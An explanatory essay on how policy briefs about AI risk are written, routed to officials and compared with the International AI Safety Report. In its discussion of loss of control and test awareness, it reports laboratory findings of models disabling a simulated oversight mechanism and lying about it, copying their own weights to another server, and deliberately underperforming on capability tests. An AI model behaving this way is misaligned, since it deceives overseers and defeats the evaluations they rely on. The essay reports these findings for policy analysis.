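# Policy Briefs on AI Risk: How They Are Structured and How Officials Use Them

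## What is a policy brief, and who writes and reads briefs on AI risk?

A policy brief is a short standalone document that sets out one policy problem, the evidence on it and, usually, a recommended action. Its intended readers are officials, meaning legislators and their staff, ministers and civil servants. Briefs on AI risk concern the harm that general-purpose AI (models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) might cause or help people cause. Typical subjects are cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Few officials have time to read the research, so people who want them to know about it, or who want a particular law, write briefs. Many of these people also give briefings, which are meetings where someone explains the issue to an official in person and often leaves a brief behind.

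Policy briefs have few fixed rules. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) defines a brief as a concise, stand-alone document that covers one policy issue and presents the evidence without jargon. The definition doesn't specify how long a brief should be or whether its author should take a side, and guides to writing briefs differ on both. *Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making* (Derstroff, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 such guides and found consistent advice only on language and layout. Of the 52 guides that gave a length, 25 advised two to eight pages, and a few allowed nearly thirty.

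*The Policy Brief* (Tessier, 2019), a guide for Canadian public health workers, places briefs on a scale from "neutral", where the author lays out options and leaves the choice to the reader, to "interventionist", where the author argues for one option and may add expert opinion. The guide also reproduces a stricter scheme from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which calls a paper a "policy brief" only if it offers ways to solve a problem. A paper that only summarizes the research on a problem is an "issue brief". Under this scheme, a paper on how AI could help someone build a biological weapon is an issue brief unless it also suggests what a government might do about it.

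### Documents easily taken for briefs

Hardly anyone keeps to such schemes. In *Components and methodology of evidence briefs for policy*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) counted eight different labels across 22 organisations that produce such documents. Only half of the organisations used "policy brief". The same label can also cover different kinds of document. A European database of parliamentary research lists POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) as a policy brief, although POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, writes research notes and does not campaign for a policy. It is safer to classify a document by who wrote it, what the author started from and what the reader must do with it.

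Government officials write internal memos, which British civil servants call submissions. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, a submission gives a minister formal evidence and a recommendation, and then serves as the record of what the minister decided. A minister has to answer a submission, but nobody has to answer a brief from outside government.

An evidence summary differs from a brief in its starting point. Lavis, Permanand and colleagues (2009), in *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 13*, explain that the author of a summary begins with a piece of research, usually a review of many studies, and reports what it found. The author of a policy brief begins with an issue that officials already care about, or should, and then gathers whatever evidence bears on the problem, the options and the obstacles to carrying them out. One could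 summarise a review of how well AI models perform on biology tasks without mentioning any law. A brief on whether firms that make synthetic DNA should have to screen their orders might use the same review, along with costs, existing rules and the views of the firms. (Lavis and colleagues' own model of a brief stops short of a recommendation, so the presence of one is a poor test.)

Parliamentary research notes are harder to distinguish from neutral briefs. POST's *Editorial policy* commits its staff to impartial, peer-reviewed work, and they choose topics partly from parliamentary business and members' questions. In June 2026, POST published a note on using AI to protect essential services from cyberattack. The staff who write these notes work for the reader's own institution and have no outside cause to advance.

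Unlike most policy briefs, which officials do not request, written testimony is prepared for a specific event. Turner Lee (2025), a scholar at the Brookings Institution, submitted hers to a US House subcommittee for a hearing on the future of AI, and opened it by thanking the members for inviting her.

The last type of document is the handout, often a single page, which a visitor leaves behind after a meeting. Torres (2026) publishes one for meetings with legislators. It lists prominent people who are worried, gives recent examples of AI systems misbehaving and proposes a policy. A separate crib sheet, which the visitor keeps, has a plan for a 30-minute meeting and answers to common objections. Unlike a handout, which can rely on the conversation before it, a brief has to make sense to someone who was not at the meeting. In practice, many briefs are also used as handouts. Beynon and colleagues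 quote the think-tank specialist Enrique Mendizabal, who describes a brief as something to leave behind after a meeting or send in advance, and says it has no influence on its own.

### Who writes them, and what they want

Four kinds of author produce most of the material on AI risk that reaches officials, and they want different things from the person reading.

Research institutes tend to want officials to build knowledge and capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) is an eight-page booklet produced with the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns. It describes three rival views of AI (mostly hype, a powerful but normal technology, or a path to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans). It recommends better testing, early-warning indicators, stricter rules for the most capable systems and funding for government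 expertise, which its three authors think make sense under all three views. The booklet names no bill, but it gives officials questions to ask anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change that person's mind and whether that evidence will arrive in time to matter.

ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly on the danger of superintelligence, seeks public commitments from lawmakers. It asks British parliamentarians to sign a statement that cites the risk of human extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. García Martínez (2026), the group's policy adviser, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 had signed by February 2026. The group has since shifted to arguing for a ban on superintelligence.

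AI companies want a say in the rules they will have to follow. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this was one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Anthropic released its own proposal that month, under which developers of the most advanced models would test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. A company that would be bound by the law it proposes knows a lot about what is workable, but it also has an obvious stake in the details. Khan went through OpenAI's text provision by provision on behalf of Congress, which seems the right way to read such a document.

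Official research services aim to help legislators understand their choices. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, is a good example of neutral writing. It typically presents options that Congress "may consider", such as writing the new federal policy on DNA screening into law, examining the industry's own standards, passing something different or continuing to leave the matter to the executive branch. The service recommends none of these, but it does summarise Anthropic's proposal, so members of Congress can read about a company's ideas without relying on a paper written by a company.

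### From the inbox to the decision

An official's staff usually read a brief before the official does. British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that their staff knew slightly more. A personal meeting can bypass the staff and is a more direct route to a parliamentarian than email. Of ControlAI's first 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with a parliamentarian and 14 were with staff alone.

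If a research institute emails a four-page brief on AI and biological weapons to the general address of a member of the US House of Representatives, an intern or junior staffer usually checks whether the sender lives in the district and sorts the message, according to *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a guide on the forum LessWrong. The average House office received an estimated 65,000 emails in 2020, or about 250 every working day, and staffers estimate that at least two thirds of incoming messages are form letters. If the junior staffer takes the brief for one more opinion about AI, nobody who works on policy will see it. The staffer will give it a topic label, perhaps send a stock reply, and add it to a tally in the office's mail report. In a 2015 survey, about half of offices listed only the top issues in that report, and a quarter included any of the senders'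 own words.

A brief does better with a congressional office's legislative staff than with the staff who handle its mail. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Office Operations* treats mail and legislation as separate functions, and legislative assistants research issues, help draft bills and advise the member. An author who knows which assistant covers technology can write to that person directly. The assistant may still leave the attachment unopened, or may read it and find that it isn't relevant to any bill. If the assistant does find it useful, the member will probably hear a summary and not see the brief itself.

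A brief has to pass through more people to reach a British minister. Lavis and colleagues imagine a senior civil servant who checks that it will not embarrass the minister by recommending something politically or economically impossible. If it passes, it may supply a paragraph for a submission, which then needs its own approval. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* mentions the press office, the finance team, the department's top official, scientists, statisticians, economists and the minister's political advisers. The submission then goes to the private office, the civil servants who run the minister's diary and papers. One former adviser told the Institute for Government that 30 to 50 submissions could arrive in a day, so the private office has to sort them. Private secretaries also tend to write a note summarising everything in the minister's "red box" of papers. According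 to the Institute for Government's *Ministers deserve better support from their private offices*, one junior minister did not know that such notes existed. By this stage, all that remains of the four pages on biological weapons may be a sentence in someone else's document.

A brief normally has an effect only if an official receives it, opens it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Beynon and colleagues describe much the same steps and explain why briefs can fail at them. Readers discard much of what they receive because of its title, source or appearance. They interpret facts to suit what they already think, and they scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Even a convinced reader may lack the power or opportunity to act.

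Losses multiply along such a chain. As an illustration, if half of all copies got through each step, one in 32, or about 3 per cent, would lead to an action, so a high opening rate doesn't guarantee many actions. People also don't always follow the steps in order. Beynon and colleagues note that they forward briefs they have not read, act on briefs they have misunderstood, and sometimes reject a message and look for more research because of it.

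### Kinds of use, and what a trial can show

Researchers usually distinguish three meanings of "acted on", and *When the messenger is more important than the message* (Fillol, McSween-Cadieux and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard terms for them. The AI cases below are possible examples of each, since there is no proof in any of them of what the official was thinking.

- **Instrumental use**: research directly changes a decision or a practice. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an amendment in the House of Commons that would create binding powers against catastrophic AI risk. Eleven MPs sponsored it, among them at least two who had signed ControlAI's statement. If it became law and its sponsors had the idea from ControlAI's material, that would be instrumental use. The House had not yet considered it when the essay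 appeared, and the overlap in names does not show where the idea came from.
- **Conceptual use**: research changes how an official understands an issue, without a traceable decision. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the International AI Safety Report, a long scientific review, when he warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. García Martínez quotes the speech. It fits conceptual use if the review gave Kyle that thought, and symbolic use if he held it already.
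- **Symbolic use**: an official cites research to justify a position already taken. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written question to the same department about Morgan Stanley research on British jobs lost to AI. The questioner asked whether ministers would now re-evaluate their AI plan. A member who wanted that anyway would be using the figure symbolically. The minister replied that the government "notes" the research.

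Fillol and colleagues count a changed opinion as instrumental use too, which makes instrumental use harder to distinguish from conceptual use, so it helps to check what a given study measured.

Much of the best evidence on briefs comes from randomised trials, which assign people to different versions of a treatment at random. Fillol and colleagues gave people who work on health policy in French-speaking Africa one of seven briefs with identical text and design. Six carried the names of different organisations and one carried no name. Because readers were assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in ratings too large to be luck must come from the name. Beynon and colleagues gave their control group a placebo, a brief on another subject. If being surveyed were enough to change people's answers, the placebo readers' answers would change too.

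A trial provides much weaker evidence on whether the result holds for other people. Beynon and colleagues emailed more than 75,000 people, and 807 completed the first survey. About 60 per cent of those worked for aid organisations or charities and 20 per cent in academia, so only about a fifth worked elsewhere, including in government. The researchers also relied on readers' own reports of what they did afterwards and cannot tell whether those reports were true. A trial that instructs people to read a brief cannot show whether they would have opened it on a normal working day. No one can observe the same parliament both with and without a brief on AI, so any claim that a particular brief led to a particular law has to rest on drafts, dates and the accounts of the people involved.

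## How does a brief differ from a scientific review of AI risk?

A scientific review is a long survey of what research shows on a subject, usually without recommendations. The main one on AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the series the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. He belongs to the 2026 edition's writing group, so he has an interest in the series, but it is hard to name a comparable review.

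### A review made for governments

The series began at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025. The UK government publishes the series, and staff at its AI Security Institute share the administrative work with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

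More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but a team of over 30 wrote the text. They worked under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who has final responsibility for it as Chair. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, an Expert Advisory Panel, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no company or government could insist on a change.

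Governments take part through the panel. According to the report's abstract, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member. China has a nominee, and the United States is not on the list. Panel members gave "technical feedback only", and according to a disclaimer at the front, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government. A summary can easily lose this distinction. Fattahi's (2026) digest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared the day after the report and describes it as "backed by over 30 countries", which counts international organisations as countries and treats nominating an expert as endorsing the result. If a brief repeats the phrase, a well-informed official has a reason to doubt the rest of the brief.

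The report is organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do today and how that might change, what emerging risks it poses, and what ways of managing those risks exist and how well they work. "Emerging" risks are those that arise from the most capable systems. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these topics after a consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel.

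None of the report's questions is about what governments should do. Bengio and colleagues state that they make no specific policy recommendations, and they keep to this almost everywhere. One exception is advice to companies rather than governments. They write that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, "should not release models without evaluating risks".

### The evidence dilemma

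The report's stated aim is to help officials with what it calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting before the evidence on a risk is in and waiting until it may be too late. The dilemma exists because AI systems improve within months, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect.

Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments decide which models need extra safety measures by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power to answer each question. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make training thresholds less effective, because a model under the limit could be as capable as one above it. Major legislation typically takes years to draft and pass, so a government that has written the wrong measure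 into law may not be able to replace it quickly.

Waiting is risky with open-weight models, for example, because nobody can recall a model after its release and users can remove its safeguards. If good evidence of danger arrives a year later, the government has already lost its best chance to act on it.

Waiting does not necessarily produce the evidence. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. Companies also withhold much of what they know about their training data and internal tests. Someone has to pay for the missing research or compel companies to disclose what they know. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to do some of this through measures such as safety evaluations and incident reporting.

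Rules of this kind make the dilemma less stark, since a government can act now to learn more later, but they don't remove it. Bengio and colleagues do not say how much evidence would justify a stronger rule. Research alone could not settle that, because the answer depends on which mistake would be worse. A brief that recommends either action or delay has to make that judgment.

### What drops out on the way to the summary

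The 2026 report is 220 pages long, with roughly 130 pages of main text and about 60 pages listing its 1,451 references. The executive summary is three pages long and follows a one-page list of recent developments. A separate extended summary for policymakers is longer than the executive summary but shorter than the full report. Each section of the full report opens with a box of "key information", which a busy reader can read instead of the whole section.

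The treatment of loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it) shows what each shorter version leaves out. The full section runs to eight pages. It explains that loss of control would require systems that have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them against human wishes, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. It describes laboratory studies, including one in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. It also reports that models that behave this way in experiments usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

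The six-point box at the start of the section omits the experiments but still reports that experts disagree. Some consider the whole scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome.

The executive summary reduces the eight pages on loss of control to three sentences. They define the term, state that current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving, and note that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. They omit the sceptics and the possibility of extinction, and they cite no references. A minister who read only these sentences would learn that the risk exists and is not immediate, but not that experts are deeply divided about it. The sentences are accurate, but they make the subject look less alarming and more settled than the eight pages do.

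Summaries can also omit proposed remedies. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology works on system safety, which manages hazards through organisations and people as well as engineering. Dobbe (2025) points out in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the 2025 edition acknowledged a need for this approach, but its executive summary did not mention that need.

Shortening the executive summary of a scientific review would not turn it into a policy brief. Bommasani makes a similar point about plain-language summaries of research papers. He argues that language models can already produce these summaries on demand, and that the summaries "do not substitute for well-written policy briefs", which apply the evidence to a particular policy setting.

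### The two compared

The table compares the 2026 report with a typical brief that recommends something. Neutral briefs fall somewhere in the middle on several rows.

| | Scientific review | Policy brief |
|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | What can AI do, what might go wrong, and how well do safeguards work? | What should this official do about this problem? |
| **How evidence is chosen** | Experts select sources across the whole subject | The author gathers whatever bears on one problem, the possible responses and the obstacles |
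| **How disagreement is shown** | Both sides, with the assumptions that divide them | Often as an objection that the author answers |
| **Who checks the text** | Outside specialists, senior researchers, government nominees, companies and civil society groups | Usually the author's own organisation, sometimes with outside reviewers |
| **Length** | 220 pages, with a three-page executive summary | Two to eight pages, in about half of the guides that give a length |
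| **Recommendations** | None to governments | Usually at least one |
| **How fast it dates** | Evidence stops at December 2025; a new edition has appeared about once a year | The request can expire with a bill or a budget, but the author can rewrite it in days |

Briefs and reviews handle disagreement differently, which is easiest to see in the case of jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. They trace part of the dispute to whether economists assume AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. A brief asking for a retraining fund can't leave that question open for long. Its author will probably argue that the fund is worth having in either case, or will pick a side.

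Both kinds of document date quickly, for different reasons. According to the 2026 report, AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. By the end of 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio's team had already written in the foreword to its *First Key Update* (2025) that AI moves too fast for one publication a year, and it issued two of these shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. The second covered safeguards. One of its findings, reported in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, was that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, with uncertain results in practice. A brief can go out of date even when its facts are still correct. Dobbe wrote his within about a week of the 2025 edition to have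 it ready for a summit in Paris five days later. Once the summit was over, the parts addressed to it no longer served their purpose.

### The research underneath

How experts choose evidence matters more for AI than for a field like medicine, where reviewers have established systems for grading studies. Bommasani notes that the 2025 edition did not require its sources to have passed peer review. Its writers judged sources themselves on originality, impact, and how openly they set out their methods, limitations and opposing views. Much AI research appears first, or only, as a preprint, so a review that waited for journals would be badly out of date. But without that requirement, readers have to trust the people choosing the evidence.

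Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that the underlying research is weaker than officials realise. They are concerned with the share of papers whose findings would hold up if a different team tested them somewhat differently. Publications in information and computer science, a category much wider than AI, rose from about 476,000 in 2019 to 819,000 in 2024. They fear that unreliable results are piling up faster than anyone can check them, which would leave officials unsure which risks to prioritise and make it easier for companies to steer regulation.

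Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their warning example from economics. In a 2010 paper, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that a country's annual growth falls by about two percentage points once its external debt reaches 60 per cent of national income. Politicians in Europe used the paper to support spending cuts. Researchers who later tried to reproduce the result found missing data, errors in the calculations, and no common pattern across the countries. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also mention the argument that eurozone governments relied on the paper to justify a treaty limit on debt of 60 per cent. That limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, so the paper can at most have lent support to an existing rule, which would be symbolic use.

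The case that AI has the same problem rests mostly on analogy. The paper cites a psychology project that confirmed 36 of 100 studies, and a cancer biology project that managed to repeat only 50 of 193 experiments and found effects 85 per cent smaller on average. It has no comparable figure for AI. Instead, it counts how many papers at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, mention GitHub, a site where researchers share code. That number has been rising, but the paper acknowledges that it is an imperfect measure. The paper proposes that researchers register predictions before an experiment, use larger samples and publish negative results. These remedies seem sensible, but they would not help an outside team that has no access to the model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than most independent researchers could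 spend to repeat the work.

Weak research is a greater danger to a brief than to a review. A review of 1,451 sources can still be sound if any one of them is wrong, but a brief may depend on a single result, and its author is most tempted to choose a striking one. For instance, Bengio and colleagues mention that in at least one laboratory study a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. In the report this is one sentence among many, close to a warning that models cannot yet reliably carry out key steps of copying themselves. If a two-page brief opened with this result, most of its argument would depend on it, and a flaw in the study would undermine the brief.

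### Turning a finding into a request

The finding that models can tell tests from real use is better supported, because both outside evaluators and AI developers have observed it. It is also a clear example of what a brief writer has to add.

Bengio and colleagues write that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". They reproduce written reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 considers whether its task is a test and, in one passage, whether to do badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. This implies that a model could pass its safety tests and still have dangerous abilities that nobody had found. They add that research into the causes is at an early stage.

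The section ends with a list of decisions that governments face, under the heading "Challenges for policymakers". They include how to support the development of reliable tests and whether to have rules about what AI systems may access and do in various settings. It also describes a tradeoff between losing some benefits by keeping AI out of critical settings and adding risk by letting it in if safeguards prove inadequate.

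In a brief for the British minister responsible for AI, an author might use the same finding to ask the minister to require developers of the most capable models to give the AI Security Institute access to them before release. The institute would see the models' written reasoning, and developers would have to report any sign that a model had recognised a test. This request specifies who can act, which legal instrument to use and when the duty applies. The author would also have to date the finding and describe its uncertainty fairly.

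The request depends on judgments that do not follow from the finding alone. It assumes that missing a dangerous ability would be worse than delaying a useful product, and that experimental evidence is enough to justify a legal duty, although some officials would want to see harm first. It places the burden on companies when taxpayers could fund better tests, and it puts the state's interest in seeing a model's reasoning above the company's interest in secrecy. It would also take time from the minister and money from the institute that could go to something else. Each of these positions is defensible, but a reasonable person could accept the whole report and still reject any of them.

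Another author could use the same finding to ask for nearly the opposite, arguing that if models behave differently under test, a government should not base licensing on test results at all and should spend the money on preparing for failures. A third might ask the minister to make companies train the behaviour out of their models. The report warns that penalising such behaviour can produce models that evade monitoring, but an author who had read only the executive summary would not know this.

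### A booklet between the two

The booklet that the Federation of American Scientists produced with the Future of Life Institute in May 2026 has features of both types. Like a review, it covers the whole subject and begins by explaining what kind of technology AI is. It also gives officials a general method, often used by national security analysts, that divides risk into threat (who might do harm and why), vulnerability (where a system could fail) and consequence (how bad the result would be). In the case of cyberattacks, AI increases the threat by making sophisticated attacks cheaper and faster. The vulnerability lies in complex digital systems and in people an attacker can deceive. The consequences can spread from one breach to other services that depend on the same infrastructure.

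Like a brief, the booklet is short and gives advice. It advises governments to build up their own expertise first, and then makes six recommendations. One, which responds to the evidence dilemma, is that governments should track a few early signs of change, such as how long AI systems can work on their own, and tie those signs to decision points. Officials would then know in advance what evidence should trigger a response, and would not have to restart the argument each time.

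The booklet falls short of a full brief because it rarely identifies who should act. It suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, should lead many of the measures for the most capable models. Most of the other recommendations are addressed to "government" or "policymakers", and none includes a cost or a date. As a result, a congressional aide could agree with all six recommendations and still have nothing to draft.

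This breadth is partly deliberate, because the authors want advice that holds up under all three rival views of AI they describe. But the booklet gives reasons to doubt that everyone would accept that advice. The authors expect people who think AI is mostly hype to find the concerns about cyberattacks overrated, and such readers may see little point in special rules for advanced models. The authors also expect people worried about superintelligence to want a "revolutionary regulatory approach", which the six recommendations do not offer. Spending on testing and expertise is probably the part all three groups could support.

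### Should a review recommend anything?

Leaving recommendations out of a scientific review helps protect its credibility. If a review ended with a call for licensing, opponents of licensing could dismiss the earlier chapters as advocacy. Recommendations also involve some judgments on which scientists have no special authority, such as how much economic growth a country should give up for safety.

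The other main reason is agreement among governments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis (2024), argues that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, also discusses this point. It would be hard to get nominees from China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom to endorse one set of AI laws, but much easier to get them to endorse a description of the evidence. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026, names the country's panel member and notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A government can promote such a report without committing itself to any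 policy.

Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 report, and each found room in it for his own government's priorities. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes that a shared understanding will build trust and help people adopt the technology. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, stresses fair access to computing power and data for poorer countries. This is evidence that neutrality makes a report widely acceptable, and also that it leaves readers free to conclude what they already thought. Neutrality also has limits as a way of gaining support. Leaving out recommendations was not enough to secure a US nominee, whatever the reason for the absence.

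The argument against a scientific review declining to recommend policies is that officials will then take advice from people whose work is checked far less. An official who reads a section on a possible catastrophe and finds only a list of difficult trade-offs will get the next step from someone else, which may be a company or campaign group with a stake in the answer.

Dobbe objects instead that the review was never neutral. He calls his response to the 2025 edition a policy brief, although it runs to 24 pages, and argues in it that safety is a property of whole systems of people, organisations and machines. In his view, a report that concentrates on technical fixes to AI models steers governments towards one kind of solution. He also complains that the 2025 edition listed risks without explaining how its writers chose them or whether the list was complete. The 2026 edition partly answers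 this complaint by explaining why it covers only emerging risks, and Dobbe appears among its informal reviewers. But the narrower scope is also a choice, and an official who relies on the 2026 edition alone will read a good deal about biological weapons but find no section on copyright.

Dobbe's objection seems right, since every review has to select and frame its material, but it is a better argument for explaining those choices than for adding recommendations. Readers can still distinguish a report that describes how well safeguards work from one that recommends that a parliament make them compulsory.

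Bommasani argues that nobody is doing the work that falls between describing evidence and recommending laws, which is bringing experts to agreement. The *International AI Safety Report* gathers evidence and records existing agreement, but its writers do not try to resolve disagreements. He wants the NeurIPS conference to take this on, borrowing from the UN's climate panel, whose authors meet repeatedly to argue out their differences and use standard terms for the remaining uncertainty. The result could be a statement of which measures are technically feasible and backed by research, which would be a firmer basis for a brief than a list of trade-offs. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem. He would not give the job to the report, which already takes more than a hundred people many months to produce.

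As a more modest change, the report could list policy options with their likely costs and effects without ranking them, as the Congressional Research Service does for members of Congress. This would give officials a starting point, and the writers could still truthfully say they had recommended nothing. Governments might then argue about which options to include.

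## How is a brief on AI risk written, part by part?

A brief on AI risk moves from a finding to a request in a few pages. Guides mostly agree on what those pages should contain. Tessier, who drew on guides published between 2008 and 2018, lists a title, a summary, the context, the results with their implications for policy, and references. Dagenais and Ridde, who have trained health researchers to write briefs for years, offer a template with much the same parts in *Policy brief as a knowledge transfer tool* (2018) and put the recommendations at the end. Neither list has a place for objections, but a brief on AI needs one because its reader will probably hear from the other side too.

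The table divides a two-page brief of about 850 words into eight parts. The guides give lengths for few of the parts, so most of the word counts are only a sensible starting point.

| Part | What it must do | Length | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Name the decision the reader faces | Up to 12 words | Naming only a field, such as "AI and biosecurity" |
| **Opening recommendation** | Give the whole request to someone who stops here | 50–75 words | Describing the paper instead of making the request |
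| **Problem** | Explain who is at risk, how badly, and why a decision is due now | 150 words | Retelling the history of AI |
| **Evidence** | Give the few findings the decision depends on, and how strong they are | 200 words | Including everything the author knows |
| **Options** | Compare two or three real choices, one of which is to do nothing | 200 words | Surrounding a favourite with options nobody wants |
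| **Chosen action** | Specify who acts, with what power or money, by when and at what cost | 100 words | "Policymakers should consider…" |
| **Objections** | Answer the best argument against the action | 100 words | Answering an easy one |
| **Sources** | Let a sceptical reader check the claims | 10–15 items at most | Citing a news story about a law instead of the law |

### From the title to the evidence

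Lavis and colleagues suggest a compelling question as the title, while Tessier wants a short, informative and catchy one. A question suits a neutral brief because it leaves the answer open. If the author wants a particular law, a statement is better. Someone who reads only the title "Require AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours" knows the request. They would not learn it from "AI incidents: challenges and opportunities".

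The opening has to be complete on its own, because a staffer may pass along only that part. Tessier recommends three to five key messages in a box, a short summary, or both. Lavis and colleagues favour "graded entry", in which each layer is longer than the last and the reader can stop after any of them. Their main model has one page of messages, a three-page summary and a 25-page report.

Dagenais and Ridde think a document of that length suits advisers, not decision-makers. They recommend two to four pages, though one decision-maker at a training session complained that even four pages was "not very brief". Tessier allows up to about six pages for policy analysts and two to four for everyone else. Most of this disagreement goes away once the author knows whether the reader decides or advises. An author writing for both can use the first page of the analyst's version as the minister's copy.

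For the problem section, Tessier suggests covering the problem's size and causes, whom it affects, what anyone has already done about it and why it calls for action now. Lavis and colleagues add that the author should describe the local setting. In their example, a brief on access to primary care in Canada had to explain that most doctors work in private practice but receive public money, because no reform would make sense without that fact. Similarly, a brief for a US state has to explain which AI companies the state can reach.

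The author also has to choose a frame. AI incidents can be framed as a matter of consumer protection, cybersecurity or emergency planning, and the choice affects which committee takes up the brief and which remedies seem natural. Tessier reports that some writers on policy recommend presenting a single interpretation of a problem, because this makes the problem more likely to reach the agenda. But it also draws attention away from other explanations, so an author who does this should at least know what the others are.

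Researchers tend to write too much in the evidence section. Lavis and colleagues want authors to search for evidence systematically and explain in plain terms how they did it. Their advice is for health policy, where authors can often start from published reviews of many studies. People writing about AI risk have fewer reviews to draw on, but they can still say in one sentence where they looked. Tessier describes an experiment by Marquez and colleagues in which health managers wanted more detail about research methods, while policymakers gave such detail little attention. Both groups wanted access to the complete data, so a link to the full study is a better use of space than a paragraph on methods.

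### Options, and whether to give an opinion

Lavis and colleagues ask for each option's benefits, harms and costs, how uncertain these are, the results of any attempts elsewhere, and the views of the people affected. They note that many officials are used to seeing three options. Tessier adds effects on vulnerable groups and the cost of inaction, which is easy to forget. An author can check the section by asking whether each option's supporters would accept how it is described.

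Guides disagree most about whether recommendations should follow the options. A brief based on Lavis and colleagues' model can end with the options, whereas Dagenais and Ridde define a brief partly by its "operational (actionable) recommendations" and want strong assertions in the conclusion. Tessier found that guides also disagree about including opinions that go beyond the evidence. Several warn that researchers who engage in activism would lose their credibility and officials' trust. Other writers doubt that purely technical advice persuades anyone, and would combine the evidence with a story that appeals to the reader's values. Researchers have since tested this approach against presenting data alone.

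An author can recommend something and keep most of that credibility by stating what the evidence doesn't cover. For example, an author might write, "No study has compared reporting deadlines. We favour the shorter one because we think a late warning would do more harm than an incomplete one." A reader can accept the first sentence, reject the second and still trust the author. Without the first sentence, a reader who disagreed would have reason to wonder what other opinions the author had presented as fact.

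### When is a recommendation usable?

Dagenais and Ridde ask authors to state who should take which steps, and when. Tessier's guide adds the money and staff an option needs, and whether the legal or administrative means to carry it out exist. Together, these give four test questions: who acts, with what legal power or budget, by when, and at what cost?

"Governments should build their capacity to oversee advanced AI" fails all four tests. Hardly anyone would disagree with it, and it doesn't require anyone to act.

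Naming an actor helps a little: "The state legislature should build the state's capacity to oversee advanced AI." But legislatures pass laws and budgets rather than hire inspectors, so the next version uses one of those powers: "The state legislature should fund a team in the state's Department of Justice to review reports of AI incidents."

To find the cost, the author can look for a government that has already estimated it, as California did for SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected an early version of the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The department also told the committee that it could not do the work without new money, so a brief that asked for the duty without the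 budget might have achieved very little.

The recommendation passes when rewritten as "In the budget year that starts in July 2027, the state legislature should give the Department of Justice $1.1 million, rising to $2 million a year, to hire eight staff. They should be reviewing reports of AI incidents by January 2028."

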